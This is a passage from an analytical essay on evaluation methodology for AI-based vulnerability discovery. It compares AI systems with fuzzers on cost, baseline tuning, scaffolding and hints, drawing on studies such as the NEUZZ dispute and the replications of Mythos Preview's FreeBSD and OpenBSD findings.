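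The real flaws are also types that random mutation handles badly. The large Jazzer run never reached 25 of the 54. Gondar with Gemini exploited 21 of those, 17 of which needed input in a complicated format, such as an archive, an XML document or a Java class file. Jazzer can also find uncaught errors and endless loops, which the benchmark mostly leaves out. The ratio of 41 to 8 therefore applies to one family of flaws and may be far too high for Java bugs in general.

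Jazzer's starting inputs matter for the same reason. Fleischer and colleagues used the sample files and dictionaries from OSS-Fuzz where these existed, but otherwise started Jazzer with no sample files. An engineer who knows that a library reads ZIP archives would give the fuzzer some ZIP archives, which takes minutes. The flat curve shows that more processor time was nearly useless with this set-up, but the extra $3,166 might have done more if spent on improving Jazzer's inputs. At $100 an hour, it would have paid an engineer for about 32 hours of this work. The conference's reviewers raised a related concern that the comparison left out stronger fuzzers.

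Results from AIxCC offer a partial check, since the competition's organisers chose the flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on Gondar, ran a standard parallel fuzzer on the 63 planted flaws from the final in *SoK*. The fuzzer had 16 cores for up to six hours on each fuzz target with a flaw, and three attempts. It found 4 of 23 Java flaws (17%, close to Jazzer's 15% on the Gondar benchmark) and 30 of 40 C flaws. The organisers had made many of the C flaws easy to find so they could test how well the AI systems fixed them. The sample files from OSS-Fuzz were also better for C than for Java. A benchmark's mix of languages can therefore greatly affect how large the AI's advantage looks.

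The seven AI systems in the final together found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 in Java and 8 in C. But they had far more to spend on computing. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, while all the fuzzing took 8,906 core-hours, which would cost about $457 at the price Fleischer and colleagues used. However, the fuzzer ran only on fuzz targets that contained a flaw, while the AI systems had to search all of them. For the Java flaws, Jazzer's flat curve suggests that a bigger fuzzing budget would not have closed the gap, but there is no similar evidence for the C flaws.

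Equal allowances also didn't produce equal spending. Teams used between 8% and 87% of their cloud budgets, and five of the seven used less than a quarter of their model credits. The winning team, Team Atlanta, spent roughly $103,000 in total. A report that gives only the limit can make two very different efforts look the same, so it should also give what each side spent.

### Paying once for a better fuzzer

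Gondar incurs model costs throughout the search. Vikram's system, Gentoo, incurs them only at the start, when a coding agent spends up to an hour writing an input generator, a program that produces valid random inputs for one library. The fuzzer then uses the generator without the model. Each generator cost about $8 to $13 on average, depending on the version of Gentoo.

Vikram compared Gentoo's generators with human-written ones on seven Java libraries, using three-hour runs repeated five times. At least one version of Gentoo reached significantly more code than the human-written generator on four of the seven. On BCEL, a library for handling Java class files, all versions reached 54% less code. The human author had used BCEL's own tools to build valid files, while the agent tried to write the files byte by byte.

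Three hours of fuzzing on one core costs about 15 cents at Amazon's price, so nearly all of Gentoo's cost comes before the run starts. A compute-matched test would let the human-written generator run for much longer, because the $12 that a typical Gentoo generator costs would buy about 234 core-hours. The extra hours might not help much if the fuzzer is already near saturation, but a three-hour test can't show whether it is. The human-written generator isn't free either, since its author's time probably cost far more than $12.

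Some of the human baselines were also weak. The one for Apache Commons Compress only produced random bytes, and Gentoo had its largest lead there, 148%. Vikram measured code coverage, not bugs, so it's unclear how many more bugs the better generators would find.

### Short cut-offs

A short time limit can favour a tool that starts with knowledge of common file formats. In *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested LISA, a system in which a model writes sequences of calls to a library and adds checks on the results. They gave LISA and the existing OSS-Fuzz targets three hours each on seven C and C++ libraries, although OSS-Fuzz normally runs for years. LISA's tests ran 45% of the code's lines on average, and the fuzzers ran 38%. The comparison gives each library's coverage only at the three-hour mark, so the fuzzers may still have been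 gaining. Yang and colleagues attribute part of LISA's lead to obstacles that slow fuzzers down in short runs.

A longer limit would not have changed Yang and colleagues' second result much. On 25 old bugs, with six hours allowed, LISA detected 12 and the fuzzers detected 2. The team had selected bugs that developers described as giving wrong answers without crashing. One bug made SQLite evaluate "0 OR 2" as 2 instead of 1. A fuzzer could produce that query in its first second and still report nothing, because it had no way to recognise the error.

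Park and Yun's comparison with a fuzzer is unbalanced in a different way. They ran Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, on V8 for 72 hours and found no bugs. AFuzz ran for about a month, worked through about 750 old reports, and found 40 bugs, three of which others had already reported. At the costs per report in their other tests, working through 750 reports would cost roughly $6,000 to $21,000. Fuzzilli's run would have cost about $177, even if it used all 48 cores of one of their servers. Google's years of continuous fuzzing on V8 are much better evidence that ordinary fuzzing would have struggled to find the same bugs than the 72-hour run is.

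### Costs that are easy to leave out

Published costs usually count only from when the tool starts running. By then, people have already built the scaffold, which is about 14,000 lines of code for Gondar and 28,000 for AFuzz. Five researchers also spent 15 person-weeks on the Gondar benchmark, which included writing fuzz targets for the 19 flaws from public records. Both Jazzer and Gondar used those targets, so leaving out that work favours neither tool in that test. But someone with a new project would have to write the targets before using either tool.

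Some preparation is specific to the AI. Before their main comparisons, Park and Yun paid $1,068 for a model to read and summarise 669 old bug reports, which is more than the $1,000 budget of a later run. They can reuse the summaries, so the fair share of that cost for each run depends on how many runs follow. For LISA, people spent about five minutes per library function collecting rules it should obey. The benchmark includes 289 SQLite functions, so covering them all would take about 24 hours of human work for a test that allows six hours of machine time. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting rules only for the functions that need them.

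Checking a tool's output can cost more than producing it. In their AIxCC study, Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents write fixes for the planted flaws. The model use cost $341, and checking the fixes by hand took two person-weeks. The manual check was necessary because 46 of 110 fixes passed every automatic test but were still wrong. Gondar's flaw reports avoid most of this checking because a detector confirms each exploit, but suspicions reported in plain English still need it.

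A budget should also include the runs that found nothing. Carlini and colleagues say the run in which Mythos Preview found an old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Training the model is the largest cost that these comparisons omit, and the hardest to assign. A model serves a huge number of users, so charging its whole training cost to one bug search would make no sense. The price of using a commercial model presumably recovers some of that cost. Fuzzers also took years of engineering, which nobody adds to the price of a core-hour. A reasonable rule for someone choosing between the tools is to count what a new user would have to pay for each, including setup and checking the results. A government deciding whether to fund the development of either tool would also have to count development costs.

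## Who should tune the baseline, and what if it is tuned badly?

Comparing two tools on equal budgets is still unfair if someone spent weeks tuning one and ran the other with its defaults. Tuning means choosing a tool's settings, version and starting inputs so that it does well on the task. Researchers usually know their own system best, and when it performs badly they suspect a mistake and look for it. They expect a rival tool to do worse, so they have less reason to check its bad results. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, attribute the resulting bias to good intentions as well as perverse incentives. Researchers who want machine learning to be useful put less effort into showing where it isn't, and prestigious venues prefer positive results.

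Suppose an AI finds $A$ flaws, the older tool finds $b$ as the researchers ran it, and it would have found $B$ with good tuning. Then

$$A - b = (A - B) + (B - b)$$

The left side is the uplift the researchers report. The first term on the right is the uplift over a well-tuned tool, and the second is the tuning gap. If the AI finds 12 flaws and the fuzzer finds 3 but could have found 5 with good tuning, the researchers report an uplift of 9, and 2 of those come from bad tuning. The reported uplift can also be too low, because someone who reruns an experiment may set up the newer tool badly.

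### The dispute over NEUZZ

A long argument about neural fuzzers may include both errors. AFL, the fuzzer that Project Zero aimed at SQLite, changes an input's bytes without any information about which ones matter. *NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) proposed using a small neural network to identify them. The network learns to predict which edges (jumps from one block of code to the next) an input will cover. Real programs switch abruptly between behaviours, but the network is a smooth function, so it has a gradient that measures how strongly each byte affects the prediction. NEUZZ changes the bytes with the largest gradients, runs the new inputs, and retrains the network on those that reach new edges.

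Dongdong She and colleagues tested NEUZZ on ten programs. They gave each fuzzer 24 hours and the same starting inputs, which AFL had produced in an hour. They reported that NEUZZ reached about three times the edge coverage of the other fuzzers and found 31 new bugs that the others missed.

Two choices may have made this lead look larger. First, She and colleagues picked NEUZZ's settings by trying options on four of the ten test programs. NEUZZ's median lead over AFL was about 4.9 to 1 on those four and about 1.8 to 1 on the other six. With so few programs, the difference could be chance, but tuning on the test programs would also produce a difference like this. Second, the scores left out edges that the starting inputs had already covered. On the program readelf, NEUZZ added 4,942 edges and AFL added 746, a ratio of 6.6. Adding the 4,490 edges already covered in AFL's first hour to both totals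 lowers the ratio to 1.8.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing*, reran the comparison on nine of the original programs and 19 others, five times each. On average, NEUZZ covered 10.5% more edges than AFL. Part of the drop comes from counting edges differently, since the lead was 35.3% by NEUZZ's own measure. The choice of programs mattered more. NEUZZ beat AFL on all nine of the original programs, covering 67% more edges in total. It beat AFL on only 10 of the 19 new ones and covered 8% fewer edges in total, mostly because of one large program, libsass. Wu and colleagues found that NEUZZ tends to do better on larger programs, which may explain some of this. They were also proposing their own improved fuzzer, PreFuzz, so they had some interest in finding weaknesses in NEUZZ.

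Their data also suggest that AFL's default settings held it back. AFL first makes a fixed series of small changes to each input, then makes random ones. The random stage found new edges about 23 times as fast as the fixed stage, but the averages imply that AFL spent only about 6% of its time on random changes. An experienced user would at least have tried AFL's option to skip the fixed stage, although this would not have made AFL 23 times as fast, because the random stage builds on inputs that the fixed stage finds.

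The sharpest challenge came a year later, when Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) published *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*. They ran NEUZZ and several other fuzzers on 23 programs, with 30 runs of 24 hours each, or almost two years of machine time per fuzzer. AFL beat NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs. They also wrote an improved version, Neuzz++, which did better than the original but still almost always lost to standard fuzzers. They found that slow default settings hurt AFL++, the actively maintained successor to AFL, most, so a study that keeps these defaults handicaps one of the strongest rivals. The study is usually called MLFuzz, after the test platform released with it.

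NEUZZ's developers replied that MLFuzz had broken their tool. *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024) lists a crash, errors in collecting both the training data and the results, and an initialisation bug in persistent mode, in which a fuzzer saves time by feeding many inputs to one running copy of a program. The training data was also noisy and had not been cleaned properly. Noise matters a lot for NEUZZ, because a network that learns the wrong link between bytes and edges will direct the fuzzer to the wrong bytes. After fixing these problems, the developers found that NEUZZ beat AFL again.

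They concluded that MLFuzz's main finding was "entirely wrong", which is a stronger claim than their rerun supports. They called the rerun preliminary. It covered four programs with five runs each, and it included AFL but not AFL++. The bugs are a good reason not to rely on MLFuzz's score of 20 to 3, but the results from four programs aren't enough to tell what the score would have been on all 23.

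The original claim of a threefold lead does not hold up as a general result, even without MLFuzz's evidence, because Wu and colleagues had already found a much smaller and less consistent lead. Their results also make it plausible that a working copy of NEUZZ beats AFL on some kinds of program. It is still unclear how NEUZZ compares with AFL++, which is the comparison that matters to someone choosing a fuzzer. MLFuzz's evidence on that comes from the disputed set-up, and the rebuttal did not compare the two.

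### How often are baselines weak?

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, looked for such problems across the field. They collected 289 fuzzing papers published at leading security and software engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023, chose 150 at random, and examined how the fuzzer in each was tested.

| Problem | Papers out of 150 |
|---|---|
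| No measure of uncertainty | 109 |
| No statistical test | 94 |
| Fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment | 83 |
| Starting inputs not disclosed | 75 |
| Missing at least one relevant leading fuzzer | 30 |
| Different starting inputs for different fuzzers | 8 |
| Unequal computing resources | 8 |
| Missing the fuzzer that the new one was built on | 4 |

Openly unequal treatment was rare. Eight papers gave the fuzzers unequal resources, and in one of those the older tool got more. Eight used different starting inputs, three of them for a technical reason. But 23 papers gave too little information about resources to judge, and 45 left it unclear whether every fuzzer had the same starting inputs. Schloegel and colleagues also did not try to measure manual tuning, so these counts don't show how often researchers carefully configured their own fuzzer and left the others on the defaults.

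Too few runs can hurt either side, since a fuzzer may simply have an unlucky day. The damage is worse if researchers add runs when their own tool is behind and stop when it is ahead. Small samples also defeat the usual statistical test, the Mann-Whitney U test, which looks only at how the results rank. With $n$ runs of each tool, the smallest two-sided p-value it can give is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

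With three runs each, the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 10%, so the test can't reach the usual 5% threshold even if every run of the new fuzzer beats every run of the old one by a huge margin. With five runs each it can, but only if the new fuzzer wins at least 23 of the 25 possible pairings. Of the 150 papers, 22 used this test with five runs or fewer.

Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs of at least 24 hours each, and many more runs when the tools perform similarly. They prefer tests based on resampling, such as shuffling the labels "old" and "new" among the runs many times and counting how often a gap as large as the real one appears. Shuffling doesn't make three runs per tool enough, because there are still only 20 ways to divide them. They also recommend reporting the size of the difference, since a statistically clear gap can be too small to matter. Researchers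 should compare a new fuzzer with both the tool it was built on and a strong, maintained competitor such as AFL++. Of the papers Schloegel and colleagues read, 53 compared against AFL and only 14 against AFL++, though the earliest papers predate AFL++.

Ten runs are cheap for a fuzzer but much more expensive for an AI system. Testing two fuzzers on ten programs at this standard takes 4,800 core-hours, or about $250 at the Amazon price in the Gondar study. Gondar's test with Gemini cost $3,051, so ten runs would cost about $30,500.

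Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims. FuzzJIT's developers had reported that their fuzzer for JavaScript engines covered 16% to 33% more code than Fuzzilli on three engines. In the rerun, it covered 2% to 12% less. Schloegel and colleagues suspect that the original study compared FuzzJIT, which is built on a recent version of Fuzzilli, with an outdated version, but they could not confirm this because FuzzJIT's developers did not reply.

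The published files for PolyFuzz, which tests programs written in more than one language, included unequal starting inputs. For one image library, PolyFuzz had 58 inputs and a rival had 39. Before any fuzzing, PolyFuzz's set covered 814 edges and the rival's covered 218. PolyFuzz's developers replied that they had used the same inputs for every fuzzer in the actual experiment but had not kept them. Poor starting inputs may also have held back Jazzer, which often had no sample files. These cases don't show how common such faults are, because Schloegel and colleagues chose papers whose experiments had already caught their attention.

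### A thousand times faster than what?

McGreivy and Hakim provide a better measure of frequency, from a field where the correct answer is easier to check. Engineers use partial differential equations to describe how fluids move, and have spent decades writing programs, called solvers, to calculate approximate solutions. Many researchers have trained neural networks to calculate them faster. McGreivy and Hakim searched for every paper up to April 2023 that compared the speed of a neural network with that of a standard solver on a fluid-related equation. They excluded one popular family of networks already known to be slower.

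They judged each comparison by two rules. First, both methods had to have equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can run orders of magnitude faster on a coarser grid if a rougher answer is acceptable, so comparing the speed of a rough neural network with that of a very precise solver is meaningless. Second, the standard solver had to be an efficient one for that equation.

Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed that the network won. Sixty of those 76 (79%) broke at least one of the rules, 2 were doubtful, and 14 used a strong baseline. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure, they generally counted a comparison as fair, so the true share may be higher. Their judgement of which solvers are efficient depends partly on expertise, but they tested it by rerunning ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard solver won seven of the ten. One network went from about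 1,000 times faster than the standard solver to 7 times faster, and another went from 24 times faster to 10 times slower.

Even a large reported advantage could therefore disappear against a well-tuned baseline. In nine of the ten reruns, the stronger solver was at least 100 times as fast as the one in the original paper. Papers with strong baselines also tended to report smaller gains. These numbers are for purpose-built neural networks from before mid-2023, and the rate for today's AI agents could be quite different. However, one cause McGreivy and Hakim identify could easily apply to agents too. The people who build the AI are often not experts in the older method, and choosing the best older method is hard even for experts.

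### Ways to get a fair opponent

The easiest remedy is to show the rival tool's developers the set-up and results before publishing. Schloegel and colleagues wrote to the developers of all eight tools they examined, and five groups answered. The developers of one, DARWIN, pointed out that a public test platform, FuzzBench, was running their fuzzer with an option they had not intended. Schloegel and colleagues switched it off for their main experiments and could report that it made little difference, instead of arguing about it after publication. According to She and colleagues, nobody asked for their help before the MLFuzz study came out. They could probably have spotted at least some of the bugs they later listed, and asking them would have delayed the study by a few weeks. Rivals have their own interests, so they should get a deadline and a chance to publish a response, but not a veto.

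Letting each side tune its own tool goes further, because whoever knows each tool best sets it up. This requires cooperation, and an old tool may no longer have active developers. It also gives both sides a reason to tune for the test itself, as NEUZZ's developers did with four of their ten programs. The organiser can prevent this by giving out one set of programs for practice and keeping another for scoring.

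A neutral party has no tool to promote but may not know either tool well. FuzzBench is neutral but still ran DARWIN with the wrong option. If MLFuzz's errors were as serious as She and colleagues say, its 30 careful runs per program gave precise measurements of a broken copy of NEUZZ. Neutral testing therefore works best when the developers of both tools can check the set-up. It also needs funding, and researchers get less credit for carefully rerunning other people's work than for building new tools.

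Researchers can also fix a tuning budget in advance, giving each side the same engineer hours and machine time. Labour will probably cost more than machine time. Forty hours at $100 an hour costs $4,000, about 40 times as much as the small Jazzer run. Leaving out the labour cost would make the fuzzer look far cheaper than it is, while skipping the tuning would make it look weaker. A company that fuzzes one library every night can spread the $4,000 over hundreds of runs, but someone checking a library once has to count all of it.

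Giving each tool the same number of tuning hours doesn't cancel out earlier work. The developers of a new system may have already spent a year adjusting it, and AFL++'s defaults also contain years of other people's work. Researchers should at least report how many configurations of each tool they tried and on which programs. McGreivy and Hakim suggest a stricter option, the registered report, in which reviewers approve the plan before the experiments begin and the journal agrees to publish whatever the result. That removes much of the temptation to keep tuning until the new system wins. It also slows the work down, which is a real drawback when a new model may come out before the plan has been reviewed.

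## How much of a result is due to the model, and how much to hints and scaffolds?

An AI system can beat a well-tuned older tool for reasons that have little to do with its language model. The scaffold may have divided the work well, or a person may have supplied a hint that narrowed the search, such as the name of the faulty file. Anyone deciding whether to buy a newer model or restrict access to it needs to know how much the model itself contributed.

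Anthropic credited Claude Mythos Preview with finding two software flaws, and in April 2026 several companies argued about how much of that result was due to the model. Anthropic had released the model only to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could fix important software before others had similar models. That restriction would achieve much less if cheap public models could already find the same flaws.

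### The two flaws and how Anthropic found them

One flaw had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years. A function copies a credential from a network message into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it fits. This is a classic mistake, and the function is only about 60 lines long.

The other flaw was 27 years old and much subtler. It was in the OpenBSD operating system's code for tracking which parts of a transmission have arrived. Explaining it requires combining three facts: the code doesn't check the start of a range, its comparisons go wrong when very large numbers wrap around, and it can then follow a null pointer and crash.

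Carlini and colleagues found both vulnerabilities with their usual scaffold, which ranks the files and gives each copy of Mythos Preview one of them. Their prompt was a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Nobody told the model which file was faulty, but the scaffold narrowed each copy's search. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many of those runs examined the faulty file, so the model's success rate on that file is unknown.

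The companies that tried to repeat these results gave their models different amounts of help:

| What the model gets | What it still has to do | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| The whole repository (all of a project's code) | Choose where to look, notice the flaw, judge that it is real | The system can find such flaws unaided |
| The faulty file | Pick out the right function, notice the flaw, judge it | The system can find the flaw if something else chooses the file |
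| The faulty function | Notice the flaw and judge it | The model can recognise the flaw once the search is over |
| The function and a description of the flaw | Check the description | The model can confirm someone else's finding |

### Starting from the faulty function

The most widely discussed test began near the bottom of this table. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function. He told them in the prompt that the function handles credentials from the network and that the sender's message sets the length of those credentials. All eight found the flaw in a single request. The smallest uses 3.6 billion of its parameters (learned numbers) at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

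Fort founded AISLE, which sells an AI system that finds and fixes flaws and can use models from several companies. So the article's conclusion, that the system matters more than the model, suits AISLE's business. But Fort is open about the test's limits and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would do in an unaided search.

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder for the same models. Only one of the eight explained it completely, a second came close, and another labeled the code secure. The prompt even included a hint to consider wraparound, which is one of the three facts needed to explain the flaw.

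After Fort published the results, a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran seven models on both versions, up to three times each. They flagged the faulty version in all 20 runs, but also flagged the repaired version in 13 of 19. Only GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was right every time.

These numbers show how little a flag was worth in this test. By Bayes' rule,

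$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of faulty code flagged}}{\text{share of clean code flagged}}$$

The fraction here is 1 divided by 13/19, or about 1.5, so if one function in a thousand has such a flaw, a flag raises the chance to about 1.5 in a thousand. Models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code than on repaired functions, which look almost identical to the faulty ones. But a test with no clean code can't show whether a model understands the flaw or calls everything faulty.

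One example of safe code isn't enough either. Fort also used a short Java program that looks open to a database attack but isn't. GPT-OSS-20B cleared it but flagged the repaired FreeBSD function three times out of three. GPT-OSS-120B flagged the Java program but cleared the repaired function.

Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it, in large part because searching produces false alarms. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 7.5 million lines of code, or about 190,000 pieces of 40 lines each. A model that wrongly flagged only 1% of those pieces would produce about 1,900 false alarms, and someone would have to pick out the real flaw from among them. Giving the model the faulty function removes that work.

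### Starting from the whole file

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much difference it makes to narrow the search to one function. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, asked five models to look for each vulnerability eight times in the whole file, then repeated the test with only the vulnerable function. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

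No run fully identified either flaw when given the whole file. When given only the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reported the flaw as their main finding and described part of its mechanism in all 16 of their runs, compared with 2 of 16 when given the whole file.

Models had difficulty with the OpenBSD flaw even when given only the function. Four of 40 runs included all three facts, and one of those four still concluded that the code was safe. Many of the others included two of the facts but missed the wraparound. Fort had prompted models to consider the wraparound, which gave them the part they found hardest.

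Semgrep's strict scoring makes the whole-file results look worse than they might to a maintainer. A full score on the FreeBSD flaw required details about how large the overflow could be, and no model supplied them, even when given only the function. The flaw also had to be the main finding. Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of eight whole-file runs, but only after reporting a different problem. Someone who read to the end of those reports might well have found the flaw.

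Eight runs is also a small number for a search, since a model that succeeds one time in five would fail all eight about 17% of the time ($0.8^8 \approx 0.17$). Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview in the same set-up, so its test shows that the file is a hard starting point for these five models, but not that Mythos Preview would have done better from there.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports better results from the same starting point. Vidoc ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 three times each in opencode, an open-source coding agent. Both found the FreeBSD flaw every time. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully reproduced the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw.

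In Vidoc's FreeBSD test, people supplied the file, and the scaffold narrowed the search within it. The prompt seems to give the answer away because it names the file, the function and lines 1158 to 1215, but Vidoc explains that the model being tested had chosen those lines itself. In a planning step, the model split the file into 42 pieces, and a separate agent then examined each one.

Splitting up a file seems to help a lot, because Opus 4.6 went from no main findings in eight runs at Semgrep to three out of three at Vidoc. The scoring and the agents' tools also differed, so splitting may not explain the whole improvement. Vidoc doesn't report how many false alarms came from the other 41 pieces. It also sells a security product built around models, so it benefits if readers conclude that the surrounding workflow matters more than access to a particular model.

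A person who knows the answer can also give hints during a run. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Provos describes replicating the OpenBSD flaw, which Provos had added to the code in 1998. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code, and Provos then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it confirmed the crash. This is weak evidence of how well the models search, since Provos knew what to look for. Provos later ran the open model GLM 5.1 in an improved version of the same scaffold, and it found an 18-year-old flaw in another library. That flaw was previously unknown, so nobody could have hinted at it. But the library had changed along with the model, so we can't tell from this run whether GLM 5.1 is as good as Claude.

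### Can a cheap scaffold do the narrowing?

AISLE replied to its critics that a good scaffold produces the narrow view without anyone knowing the answer. Fort tested this in *System Over Model* by building a simple scanner called nano-analyzer. For each file, a model first describes what the code does and where outside data enters. A second request looks for flaws, and several more check each suspicion using text searches of the whole repository. The scanner examines every file, so it doesn't rank them.

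Fort ran six models on the FreeBSD file in its faulty and repaired versions. Three of them had also taken the earlier function test, so their results show what changed:

| Set-up, same three models | Faulty code flagged | Repaired code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Function alone, one request | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Whole file, with the scanner | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The models had less help in the second test and missed the flaw more often, but a flag was stronger evidence that the flaw was there. The fraction in Bayes' rule rose from about 2.3 to 6. The samples are small, and the last column counts only alarms about this particular flaw, so the scanner may have raised other false alarms in the same file.

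Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model. Hundreds of suspected bugs passed the scanner's checks. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with the help of coding assistants, and found several real bugs. The maintainer of the affected code confirmed at least one of them. Model use cost under $100 in total for this scan, a scan of the OpenBSD kernel, and all the tests. Vidoc's scans cost up to $30 per file, so scanning the FreeBSD kernel that way could cost about $1 million.

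So narrowing the search can be cheap, and it can lead to new bugs. But Fort doesn't report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw, and the FreeBSD flaw is the easier of the two. The evidence that a small model in a good scaffold can replace Mythos Preview is therefore strongest for simple memory errors, which the scanner's prompts were written to find.

An outside rerun shows that this approach can produce many false alarms. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, the scanner approved 30 findings. Only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the famous flaw. The model had dismissed that flaw because of a length check that doesn't exist in the code. This was bad luck, since the model found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the file.

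clearbluejar then added one stage, in which the same model had to show that an attacker could reach the suspicious code. This cut the 30 findings to 5. When given the FreeBSD flaw, the stage kept it five times out of five. The model was unchanged, so the scaffold deserves the credit for the shorter list. clearbluejar, who sells training in building such systems, had already read the 30 findings before adding the stage, so it still needs testing on other code.

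When a test uses known flaws, there is always a risk that the prompt or scaffold reflects the answer. Eddie Zhang avoided this by using an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a web program for managing network addresses. According to a summary by PentesterLab (2026), Semgrep's scanner missed the flaw, as did an autonomous AI system called Strix after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. Frontier models, the most capable available, found it only some of the time. A local model found it every time when used in a simple scaffold that went through the code file by file.

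The local model wasn't necessarily better at spotting flaws, because almost every model found this one once the review reached the right file. Its scaffold guaranteed that it would reach that file, but this took 120 million tokens, twice what Strix used. The flaw is real, although it affects a feature that is off by default, according to *CVE-2026-12194 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. PentesterLab, which sells security training, doesn't report the number of runs or false alarms, and a scaffold that makes a model inspect every file could produce many false alarms.

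### Running every model in every scaffold

Zhang's comparison changed the model and the scaffold together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The same problem affects Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), a test on one type of access-control flaw. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of real flaws found with the share of reports that are correct. GLM 5.2 with only a prompt scored 39%, Claude Code 32%, and Semgrep's own pipeline 53% to 61%. Semgrep credits its scaffold with much of that lead. Testing this would require running GLM 5.2 and Claude inside the pipeline and comparing their scores.

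A crossed design does this systematically, by running each model in each scaffold with the same hints. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, came close. They gave AI agents 60 tasks, each of which asked for an input that would make a real C or C++ program take a particular path. The agents could check how close each attempt came. Five models ran in both of two general-purpose scaffolds, Claude Code and Terminus 2:

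| Model | Solved in Claude Code | Solved in Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% |

On average, the models solved 33% of the tasks in Claude Code and 7% in Terminus 2. That 26-point gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in either scaffold. The best model also changes with the scaffold. GLM-5.2 leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 6.7 points in Claude Code but trails it by 10.7 in Terminus 2. Each model had one attempt per task, and 6.7 points is only four tasks, so GLM-5.2's lead in Claude Code could be chance. But if a model's value depends this much on its scaffold, no single percentage of a result can be credited to the model.

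Feedback acts as a hint, and Shi and colleagues also tested the models without it. In Claude Code, Qwen3.8-Max solved 50.0% of the tasks without feedback and 55.0% with it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 8.3% to 35.0%. Feedback therefore narrowed the gap between them from about 42 percentage points to 20. Fort's first FreeBSD test may have hidden differences between models in the same way, since every model can do a task if it gets enough help.

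Help also benefited weaker models most in a search for real flaws. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran four models on a commercial-grade codebase whose flaws were not public. They replaced a minimal prompt with a detailed one that listed types of vulnerability and explained how to avoid false alarms. GLM-5.1 went from 30.5 confirmed flaws per run to 71.5, and the stronger GPT-5.5 went from 80 to 86.5. GLM-5.1's rejected or unresolved reports also rose, from about 5 to about 28 per run, so part of its gain came from reporting more readily. The four models ran in different agent software, and Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that this muddles comparisons between them. Comparing prompts for the same model is safer, though with two runs per condition the results are rough.

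The model still matters. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points from OSS-Fuzz. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest of five severity categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also reached the most severe category, complete control of the program, on ten targets, which the older models never did. Anthropic sells these models and so has an interest in the result, but all three attempted the same task, and the new model's advantage was largest on the hardest part of it.

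Nobody in the dispute tested each model in each scaffold, which would settle the question. For the OpenBSD flaw, such a test could run Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and a cheap open model in each of Anthropic's, Vidoc's and AISLE's scaffolds, with the same file and no other hint. Running each of the nine combinations ten times on the faulty version and ten times on the repaired one would take 180 runs and cost at most $5,400 at $30 each. Checking the reports would take extra time, and repeating the test on whole repositories would cost far more. The models' training data would also have to predate April 2026, when Anthropic published the answer.

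## What does it show when a second tool finds what the first left behind?

A project that has used a fuzzer for years has already fixed most of the flaws the fuzzer can find. If an AI system then searches the same code, nearly every flaw it finds is one the fuzzer missed. This would be true even of a poor AI system. This is an order effect, meaning the result depends on which tool went first.

Suppose tool A can find 40 flaws in a library and tool B can find 30, and 20 of these are the same flaws. Together they find 50 in either order, but the credit changes:

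| Order | First tool finds | Second tool adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 40 | 10 |
| B, then A | 30 | 20 |

If A runs first, B's developers can truthfully announce that B found ten flaws A missed. A finds more flaws than B, but anyone who sees only this announcement will probably conclude the opposite. The order also understates what B can do, because B gets credit for only 10 of the 30 flaws it can find.

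### curl before and after the AI tools

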